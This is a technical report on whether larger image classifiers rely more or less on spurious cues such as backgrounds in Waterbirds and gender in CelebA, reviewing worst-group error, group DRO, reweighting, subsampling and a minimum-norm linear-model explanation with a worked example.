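# Does Overparameterization Worsen or Cure Reliance on Spurious Correlations?

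## The question and how it is measured

An image classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into classes. If nearly every waterbird in its training pictures has water behind it and nearly every landbird has trees, it may learn to use the background instead of the bird, and so label a mallard on a forest floor a landbird. It will still classify most pictures correctly, because most follow the pattern, but it will make mistakes on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The match between background and label is a spurious correlation, one that holds in most training examples but not in all.

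Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models rely on such cues more or less. In 2020 one group found that larger networks did worse on the pictures that break the pattern. Others have reported that larger models, including OpenAI's CLIP (trained on captioned pictures from the web), rely on such cues less. These experiments did not all enlarge the same thing or train it in the same way, so the answer depends heavily on how the terms are defined.

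### Groups and the worst-group error

Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the bird benchmark that much of this literature uses. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used that benchmark to study model size.

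A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious feature, such as the background, matches the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Each example has an input $x$ (the pixels), a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature. A group $g = (y, a)$ consists of all examples with the same $y$ and $a$, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is a group that is rare in training and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

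Average error is a poor gauge of the problem, because the minority groups are too small to move it much. Researchers instead compute the error within each group and keep the highest:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w; (x,y)) \mid g\,\right]$$

Here $w$ is the model, and $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ equals 1 when the model mislabels an example and 0 otherwise. The expectation is therefore the share of the group that the model mislabels. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this number.

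Researchers must identify and annotate the spurious feature before they can compute worst-group error, so a model that relies on a cue they missed can still score well. A high worst-group error also doesn't prove that the model relies on the annotated cue. The model can do badly on a group because that group's images are harder to classify or its labels are noisier, a complication of real datasets that Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper. A wide gap in error between two groups that share a label and differ only in background is better evidence that the model relies on the background.

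### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), using its pixel-level outlines, and pasting them onto scenes from another collection, Places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds such as gulls, terns and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds. All other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background.

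In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The sets were balanced this way because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. As a result, anyone who tunes a model on the validation set has far more examples of the rare groups than a random slice of the training data would give. The plain average over the test set also no longer describes the training distribution, so the reported average weights each group by its share of the training data.

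The other standard task is to tell blond hair from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender is the spurious feature, and its correlation with hair color was already in the collection rather than constructed for the task. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of every group in both datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
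|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
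| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the background is a strong cue in both directions: 98% of the training pictures with a land background show a landbird, and 85% of those with a water background show a waterbird. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training set correctly but misclassify every picture in both minority groups. In CelebA, gender is a strong cue in only one direction. Of the men, 98% are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. Gender helps a classifier only in combination with partial evidence about hair colour, by making it more likely to predict "blond" for women and less likely to for men. Blond men are the only group that is both rare and pushed towards the wrong label.

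The test set also has only 180 pictures of them, so one more mistake raises the group's error by over half a percentage point, and an error rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points. Small differences in worst-group error on CelebA are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across repeated runs and models.

Waterbirds has a different weakness in that some of its labels are wrong. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported in *MaskTune* that some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) shows the same kind of error in a task built on the Waterbirds data. Its list of 36 "seabirds" includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee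 and the Eastern Towhee, none of which lives at sea. A plausible guess is that a careless text match caused these mistakes, since all three names contain the letters "tern" and terns are on the list.

The errors matter more than their number suggests because some fall in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A meadowlark pasted onto a forest is counted in that group, so a model that correctly classifies it as a landbird is marked wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the pictures with extra birds, corrected the species and released the revised dataset. An ordinarily trained network reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected data, against the 60% that the 2019 paper had reported on the original. The two papers used separate training runs, so the labels may not account for the whole difference, but it is large enough to make absolute figures on Waterbirds suspect.

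Most researchers still use the original version. LaBonte and colleagues note the wrong labels but use the uncorrected version because that is standard practice, and the species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the meadowlark, the pewee and the towhee as water species. Comparing a small and a large network on the same flawed data is still informative, but the wrong labels could skew the comparison because a larger network may be better at fitting them too.

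### What training minimizes

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ is a smooth penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, the background alone is enough to predict the label correctly for 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, and the 240 exceptions contribute a twentieth of the terms in the sum.

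Reweighting changes the proportions. It divides each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, the fraction of the training set that belongs to the example's group:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; (x_i, y_i))$$

After reweighting, each of the four groups carries a quarter of the total weight. One waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and in CelebA one blond man counts as much as 52 non-blond women. A classifier that uses only the background has an error of 5% when every example has the same weight, but 50%, no better than chance, after reweighting. Reweighting should therefore make the cue useless to any model that cannot handle the exceptions in some other way.

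The method needs group labels for the training data, though not at test time, and in practice these labels may not exist. Class balancing needs only class labels. It gives the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, equal weight by discarding, repeating or reweighting examples, but it does not balance the groups within each class.

### Interpolation and double descent

A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, and usually many more. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. ResNet-50, a standard image network with 23.5 million parameters, has about 4,900 parameters for each training picture in Waterbirds. A network this large can memorize an exception, fitting it through details peculiar to that one picture, so that the fit does not carry over to similar pictures. Stopping training early or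 penalizing large weights can keep even a network this large from reaching zero training error.

Statistics textbooks long warned that models of this size have so much freedom that they fit the noise in their data. But in experiments with neural networks and simpler models, test error first falls as the number of parameters grows, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and often falls again beyond it, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019. The usual explanation is that a model at the threshold has barely enough freedom to fit its data and can pass through every noisy point only by bending sharply, whereas a much larger model can fit the same points in many ways and training tends to settle on a smoother one. This was good reason to expect larger networks to do better on spurious correlations too. But the error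 in those curves is an average over test data drawn like the training data. In a dataset skewed like Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of that average, so it can fall while the error on those groups rises.

### Three things "a larger model" can mean

One way to enlarge a model is to add parameters and train it from scratch on the same data. Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA in 2020, widening a small ResNet from width 1 to width 96. On Waterbirds they instead used a pretrained network of fixed size to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and varied only the size of the trainable part on top, which used from 1 to 10,000 random combinations of those numbers. In both cases the larger and smaller models learned from the same data, which makes this the cleanest test of the effect of parameter count.

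Another way to increase model size is to start from a larger network already trained on a large general dataset and adapt it to the task. LaBonte and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-V2 networks with between 3.4 million and 87.7 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, before training on birds or faces. The data are again the same at every size, but the networks differ in how much they can retain from pretraining. A network that already has good features for telling birds apart may rely less on the background than one that must learn those features from 4,795 composites.

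The word can also refer to a larger model trained on far more data, as with CLIP. Such models often perform zero-shot classification, which means they classify without training on the task's own examples, so the skewed Waterbirds training set is not used. *SpurLens* (2025), which presents a method for finding spurious cues in language models that accept images, notes that Waterbirds plants a strong correlation in training and removes it at test time, while a zero-shot model brings whatever correlations its own training data contained. The paper adds that such a model may do poorly on the composites because they look unlike real photographs, and not because of the background. Researchers still use the benchmark this way. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a version of Qwen3-VL, a recent model of this kind, whether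 a Waterbirds picture shows a landbird or a waterbird, and tells it to ignore the background.

More data also raises the interpolation threshold. A network that easily fits a few thousand pictures may be unable to fit a web-scale collection, so the largest model in a comparison is not necessarily overparameterized in the strict sense. The experiments differ in which of these factors they change, and some change several at once. When a web-trained model does better than a small one trained on ImageNet, the comparison alone cannot show whether the gain comes from the parameters or the data.

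## Width experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds

Sagawa, Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang avoided this problem in 2020 by keeping the training data fixed and changing only the size of the model. They had reason to suspect that larger models would do worse, because a year earlier Sagawa, Koh and colleagues had tried to train networks to do well on every group, and on CelebA this worked only when they stopped the network from fitting all of its training data.

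### Group DRO and regularization

The method that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019 is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimizes the average loss within whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, a network cannot improve its score by getting better at landbirds on land. The training algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to one. It alternates between raising the weights of high-loss groups, by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and updating the network with each example's gradient scaled by its group's weight. Reweighting needs the same group labels and also gives rare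 groups more influence, but it fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, whereas group DRO adjusts them as the losses change.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset under three settings. With standard settings, the network fitted at least 99.9% of the training pictures in every group. In the second setting they raised the penalty on large weights from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In the third they stopped training after a small number of epochs (passes through the data). The paper gives accuracies, and subtracting them from 100 gives these worst-group test errors:

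| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0% | 23.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Strong penalty | 78.7% | 15.4% | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| Early stopping | 93.3% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 11.7% |

The 40.0% error in the first row is for waterbirds on land, and most of it is due to the background. In slides for a talk on the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues reported an error of 5% for waterbirds on water and 40% on land, and 0.4% for landbirds on land and 21% on water.

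On CelebA, group DRO made no difference under standard settings. The network had fitted every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing to even out. Regularization, such as a strong penalty or early stopping, prevents a perfect fit, so some training examples must keep a substantial loss. Ordinary training leaves that loss on the rare groups because they barely affect the average, while group DRO evens it out across groups. Regularization therefore made ordinary training worse and group DRO much better.

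Waterbirds fits this account less well. In Sagawa and colleagues' results, group DRO cut worst-group test error from 40.0% to 23.1%, with training accuracy at 100% in every group, although they wrote that it did not improve worst-group test accuracy under standard settings. Evidently the training objective can affect how a network classifies new images even when the network fits the training set perfectly.

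They also compared group DRO with reweighting, this time tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each method. Worst-group error on Waterbirds was 8.6% with group DRO, 12.0% with reweighting and 36.3% with ordinary training. On CelebA, the errors were 11.1%, 16.7% and 52.2%. On these image tasks, reweighting gave most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training, as long as the network was kept from fitting its training data too closely. On a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training.

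### The two size sweeps

A smaller model also fits its training data less closely, so the 2019 results suggested that reweighting might work on small models without a strong penalty. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 with two kinds of model.

On CelebA they trained a ResNet-10, a ten-layer network in the same family as ResNet-50, and varied its width from 1 to 96. Width sets the number of channels in each layer, and so how many patterns the layer can respond to. Each channel connects to every channel in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

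On Waterbirds they used a fixed pretrained network to turn each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. They multiplied this list by a random matrix $W$ with $N$ rows, set negative results to zero, and trained a logistic regression on the outcome:

$$f(x) = w^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(W\phi(x))$$

Training changed only the $N$ numbers in $w$, with $N$ between 1 and 10,000. All the random features come from the same $\phi(x)$, so a larger $N$ adds no information about the picture and mainly gives the model more freedom to fit individual training pictures. The CelebA experiment isolates this effect less well, because a wider ResNet-10 can also learn better image features, which might have helped it recognize hair colour.

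Both sweeps used the reweighted loss. The results were:

| Dataset | Smaller model | Worst-group test error | Models with zero training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-10 of width 1 | 25.6% | Wide ResNet-10 | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% | Best of those up to 10,000 features | 42.4% |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. Anyone who chose a model by its average error would have picked one of the largest, which were among the worst for the minority groups. On CelebA, the large networks misclassified more than half of the examples in their worst group, despite the reweighting.

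These differences are too large to be explained by small test sets. If blond men were the worst group at both sizes, the narrow network misclassified 46 of the 180 in the test set, and the wide ones misclassified at least 109. The Waterbirds gap is smaller, at 16 points, but each group of waterbirds has 642 test pictures, so the standard error is about 2 points.

This result depended on reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. Under ordinary training, a small model can rely on the background and still get only about 5% of examples wrong. A large model can rely on the background too, and memorize the exceptions. Neither does well on new waterbirds on land. Reweighting makes errors on the exceptions count for more, and a small model cannot memorize many of them, so it has to use the bird. A large model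 can still memorize them. The experiments therefore show that increasing model size removed the benefit of reweighting.

This distinction is often missed. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, describe the 2020 study as varying the width of ResNet-18s under class-imbalanced ordinary training, but the sweeps behind its headline result used a different architecture and a different objective. Other researchers have since varied model size under ordinary training, and their results are separate evidence.

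### Simulations with two controls

CelebA and Waterbirds differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which property of the data makes model size harmful. Sagawa and colleagues therefore generated artificial data in which they could change one property at a time. Each of the 3,000 training points had a label $y$ and a spurious value $a$, each either 1 or −1. The two matched in 90% of the points, which made 2,700 majority points and 300 minority points.

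The model did not see $y$ or $a$ directly. It saw a set of core features that were noisy readings of $y$ and a set of spurious features that were noisy readings of $a$:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} I), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} I)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, and the two variances set the amount of noise. With reweighted logistic regression on random features, as in the Waterbirds experiment, larger models again had lower average error and higher worst-group error.

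The first control was the majority share, the fraction of training points in which $a$ matches $y$. At 50% the spurious feature has no correlation with the label. The second was the ratio

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

which measures how informative the spurious features are about $a$ relative to how informative the core features are about $y$. When $r$ is high, a model can read the background easily but struggles to make out the bird.

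Increasing model size raised worst-group error the most when the majority share and $r$ were both high. As Sagawa and colleagues lowered either one, this effect shrank and eventually reversed, so that larger models had lower worst-group error. The kind of model and the training objective stayed the same throughout, so overparameterization can help or hurt the worst group depending only on the data.

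Sagawa and colleagues propose that a model with zero training error has to memorize the points its general rule gets wrong. A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorize the minority points, while one that relies on the core feature must memorize the points whose core feature is too noisy. A high majority share means fewer minority points to memorize, and a high $r$ means more noisy points, so both favor the spurious feature. They later proved a version of this for a linear model.

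The simulations predict the direction of the effect better than its size. The majority share of a real dataset is easy to calculate once someone has annotated the groups, but there is no agreed way to measure $r$ for photographs. We can guess that a background of open sea is easier to recognize than the difference between a mallard and a crow, but we can't use that guess to calculate the width at which a network will start to do worse.

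A model can also prefer the spurious feature when the core feature is not noisy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, built a similar artificial task in which the core feature alone separates the classes with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. The spurious feature again matched the label in 90% of cases, but they scaled it to four times the size of the core feature, which made it faster to learn. They also added 1,200 features of pure noise. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. Reweighting solved the task only if training stopped at the right moment, and its worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. A model can therefore rely on a spurious feature because it is prominent in the input, as well as because it is informative.

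### Subsampling against reweighting

Making the birds clearer in a fixed set of photographs is hard, but deleting pictures can lower the majority share. Subsampling does this by cutting every group to the size of the smallest. In CelebA the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men, so a subsampled training set has 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the original. In Waterbirds it would have 224 pictures, or 4.7%.

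Subsampling and reweighting both give the four groups equal total weight. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that the two methods have the same solution with unlimited data, because a group's weight exactly cancels its frequency. They can therefore lead to different models only because the training set is finite.

Logistic regression gives the simplest example of how it arises. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, training without regularization gradually approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Only those nearest points, called support vectors, determine the boundary. As Idrissi and colleagues explain, multiplying a point's loss by 52 does not move the point, so the final boundary is the same as without the weights. Deleting examples can move the boundary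 by removing support vectors. The proof covers only linear models, but it suggests why reweighting might need early stopping or a strong penalty in a large network while subsampling might not.

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on the 3.4% subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Reweighted networks large enough to fit all the data had errors above 60%, and even the reweighted network of width 1 had an error of 25.6%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of size, so larger networks did better on the worst group.

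But the subsampled network had an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for an ordinarily trained network of width 96. Blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so better results on them can lower the average error by less than one percentage point, while discarding more than 157,000 other training pictures raises the error on everyone else. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake on each group is.

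Sagawa and colleagues noted that more data and larger models both reduce average error, but that using both may not give good worst-group error. Their 2019 results show that a large network can use all the data and still do well on the worst group if something other than its size limits how closely it fits the training data. A ResNet-50 trained with group DRO on all of CelebA, with a tuned penalty and stopping point, had a worst-group error of 11.1% and an average error of 7.1%, both lower than the subsampled ResNet-10's. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subsampling.

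### Whether the advantage of subsampling has held up

The width sweep appears to have no published replication. Several researchers have compared subsampling with reweighting, though mostly at a single model size. The most careful comparison, by Idrissi and colleagues, used two image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text tasks. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

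With that much tuning, the two methods performed almost equally well. Subsampling had a worst-group error of 14.4% on CelebA and 10.9% on Waterbirds, against 15.7% and 12.4% for reweighting. Averaged over all four tasks, the errors were 21.2% and 21.6% respectively, and differences this small are within the variation between runs. But when Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, the error rose by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 for subsampling. Consistent with the 2020 study, subsampling has a large advantage in networks that train for a long time with little regularization, but hardly any when the regularization is well chosen.

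Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping may turn reweighting into a form of subsampling. Their version of reweighting draws examples at random, with replacement, so that each group appears equally often. Their best reweighted run on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. If an epoch consists of 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land was drawn about 64 times, while more than a third of the landbirds on land were never drawn.

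This kind of tuning needs a validation set with group labels, and the results depend heavily on it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for reweighting and 10.4 for subsampling. They recommended trying subsampling first, partly because it depends less on how models are chosen and is faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33.

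In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found a similar weakness in reweighting with a newer network, ConvNeXt-V2 Base, although they balanced classes rather than groups. On CelebA, they trained for about three times the usual number of steps. Giving the rarer class more weight, or showing it more often, helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of a network trained without balancing. Deleting pictures from the larger class worked better on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 also removes most of the 184 landbirds on water. Deletion is safe only if it spares the rare groups, which usually requires knowing which examples belong to them. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* shows theoretically that subsampling and reweighting both get worse as the labels for the spurious feature become less reliable,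 while ordinary training is unaffected because it doesn't use those labels.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyzes when deleting data helps maximum-margin classifiers, where extreme points determine the boundary. If the data distribution has tails, as the normal distribution does, a large group will usually contain more extreme points than a small one. These push the boundary toward the small group and cause errors there. Cutting the groups to equal size evens out the extremes. Deletion doesn't help with a uniform distribution, which has no tails.

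In some settings, deleting examples from the common class increases error. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the last layer of a network on data with one rare class. Deleting enough examples to balance the classes raises the number of parameters per example, fivefold if the rare class makes up a tenth of the data. Deletion gave much higher error on both classes than a weighted loss did, and the gap grew as the model became more overparameterized. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the imbalance here is between classes, with no separate spurious feature to decouple from the label. Deletion therefore discards information without bringing the benefit it had on CelebA.

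A small experiment from August 2026 raises more doubt about the claim that reweighting fails in large networks. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all of Waterbirds, sampling equally from the four groups. Worst-group error was 14.2%, against 42.7% for ordinary training with the same number of epochs. Kumar ran each method only once, did not test subsampling and does not report whether the rebalanced network reached zero training error. Still, the improvement is far larger than one would expect if having 23.5 million parameters cancelled the benefit of reweighting. It also resembles the 2019 result on Waterbirds, where group DRO helped even though the network fit the training data perfectly.

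Both of those networks were pretrained, and training updated all their layers. The 2020 sweeps used a ResNet-10 trained from scratch and a logistic regression on frozen features. Pretraining could explain why reweighting still helped, but neither experiment included a ResNet-50 trained from scratch for comparison.

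## Why memorizing the exceptions can be the cheapest fit

A large model can reach zero training error whichever feature it relies on, as long as it memorizes the points that feature misclassifies. The training loss is close to zero either way, so it does not by itself explain which fit training reaches. Sagawa and colleagues worked this out for a linear model in 2020. Training in that model approaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, and each memorized point makes the weights larger.

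### A linear model with noise features

Each input in their model has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

The label $y$ and the spurious value $a$ are again 1 or −1, and the noise features carry no information about either. Dividing by $N$ keeps the squared length of each noise vector close to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ when $N$ is large.

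The noise matters because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the classifier adds a multiple of one training point's noise vector to its weights, its output changes on that point and hardly at all on any other. Sagawa and colleagues write the noise part of the weights as a sum over the training points,

$$w_{\mathrm{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

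and count a point as memorized when its coefficient $\alpha_i$ is large. A test point has a new noise vector, almost perpendicular to all the old ones, so these corrections do nothing for it.

Here $N$ stands in for model size. The classifier has two weights and cannot memorize anything when $N = 0$, but it can fit any labels when $N$ is far above the number of training points. In this overparameterized range, its worst-group error closely matches that of the random-features models in the earlier simulations. The errors differ when the models are very small, because a few random projections lose much of the core feature.

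### Why reweighting stops working at zero training error

The shape of the logistic loss explains why weighting the training examples does not move the maximum-margin boundary. For a linear classifier $w$, the margin of a training point is $m_i = y_i(w \cdot x_i)$, which is positive when the classifier gets the point right. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Once every margin is positive, doubling $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and training keeps enlarging $w$ while its direction settles.

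At large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so the points with the smallest margins dominate the sum. A point with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as a point with margin 20. For weights of a given length, lowering the loss comes down to raising the smallest margin. We can state the same problem the other way round by requiring a margin of at least 1 on every point and looking for the shortest weight vector that achieves it:

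$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The solution is the minimum-norm separator, and it points in the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this direction as the number of steps goes to infinity. So does training with a penalty on squared weights as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Multiplying a point's loss by $k$ does not change this limit, because

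$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln k)}$$

A weight of $k$ thus has the same effect as subtracting $\ln k$ from the margin. For example, the 62-fold weight on waterbirds on land is equivalent to subtracting about 4.1, which is a large correction when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

The same arithmetic may explain why early stopping helps. Each gradient step is proportional to the remaining loss, so margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and a correction of 4.1 can matter for many steps. This may be part of why rebalancing still helped in Kumar's short fine-tuning run on Waterbirds.

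A penalty on large weights stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Sagawa and colleagues raised this penalty to 0.1, which kept even large models from reaching zero training error. Worst-group error fell for large reweighted models on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data. The best model was still small on CelebA and the artificial data, although larger models now did better on Waterbirds. A strong penalty therefore reduces the harm from size but does not reliably remove it.

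### Comparing the two fits

Memorizing a point through its noise vector requires a coefficient of about $1/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, their contributions to the squared norm add up, so the total grows in proportion to the number of memorized points.

Sagawa and colleagues compare two extreme ways of separating the training data. A classifier that ignores the core feature has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ minority points, while one that ignores the spurious feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all $n$ points. They prove that the squared norms satisfy

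$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first inequality holds for at least one separator that ignores the core feature, and the second for every separator that ignores the spurious one. When minority points are rare enough, the spurious fit has the smaller norm.

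Theorem 1 extends the comparison to classifiers that use both features. It requires that

- the majority makes up at least $1 - 1/2001$ of the training set, and there are at least 100 minority points;
- the core feature is noisy, with $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} \ge 1$;
- the spurious feature is nearly noiseless, with $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} \le 1/(16 \log 100 n_{\mathrm{maj}})$;
- the noise vectors are short enough that memorization is expensive, with $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} \le n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$.

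Under these conditions, once $N$ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. The second bound is for a model with no noise features, trained with reweighting on data with a majority share of exactly $1 - 1/2001$, $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} = 1$ and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} = 0$. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 as the majority and minority both grow without limit. The core feature alone would give an error of about 16% in this setting, so the bound is somewhat loose.

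The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than those in the image experiments. With 100 minority points, it requires at least 200,000 majority points and a spurious feature with a standard deviation below about 0.06. The theorem proves that increasing model size can cause this kind of harm, but the evidence that it happens at milder imbalances comes from the simulations and image experiments.

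The account also assumes that the model relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model could rely on the spurious feature even if the core feature were noiseless, if using the core feature required larger weights. This seems to be the case in the artificial task of Idrissi and colleagues, where the spurious feature was four times the size of the core feature and so needed only a quarter of the weight to produce the same margin.

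### A worked example

Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that there are 1,000 training points. The spurious cue and the core cue are each 1 or −1. The spurious cue matches the label on 950 points, and the core cue matches it on 80% of the points in every group. Each point has its own noise vector, which has a squared length of 100 and is perpendicular to all the other noise vectors.

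If the two cues give a point a margin of $m_i$, the noise has to supply the missing $1 - m_i$, which adds $(1 - m_i)^2/100$ to the squared norm. The minimum-norm separator therefore minimizes

$$w_{\mathrm{core}}^2 + w_{\mathrm{spu}}^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{(1 - m_i)^2}{100}$$

The margin $m_i$ takes four values, depending on which cues are right:

| Points | Core cue | Spurious cue | Margin from the cues |
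|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | right | right | $w_{\mathrm{core}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ |
| 190 | wrong | right | $w_{\mathrm{spu}} - w_{\mathrm{core}}$ |
| 40 | right | wrong | $w_{\mathrm{core}} - w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | $-w_{\mathrm{core}} - w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ |

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$1100\,w_{\mathrm{core}} + 540\,w_{\mathrm{spu}} = 600, \qquad 540\,w_{\mathrm{core}} + 1100\,w_{\mathrm{spu}} = 900$$

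The solution puts a weight of about 0.19 on the core cue and 0.73 on the spurious cue. The largest margin from the cues is then 0.91, so every point needs some contribution from the noise, as the formula assumes. The total squared norm is 2.34. The smallest squared norm using only the spurious cue is 2.64. Using only the core cue, it rises to 6.73 because the core cue is wrong on 200 points and the spurious cue on 50.

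On a new point the noise contributes nothing, and the core cue's weight, though positive, is always too small to override the spurious cue. The classifier therefore gets every majority point right and every minority point wrong, for an average error of 5%, even though its training error is zero.

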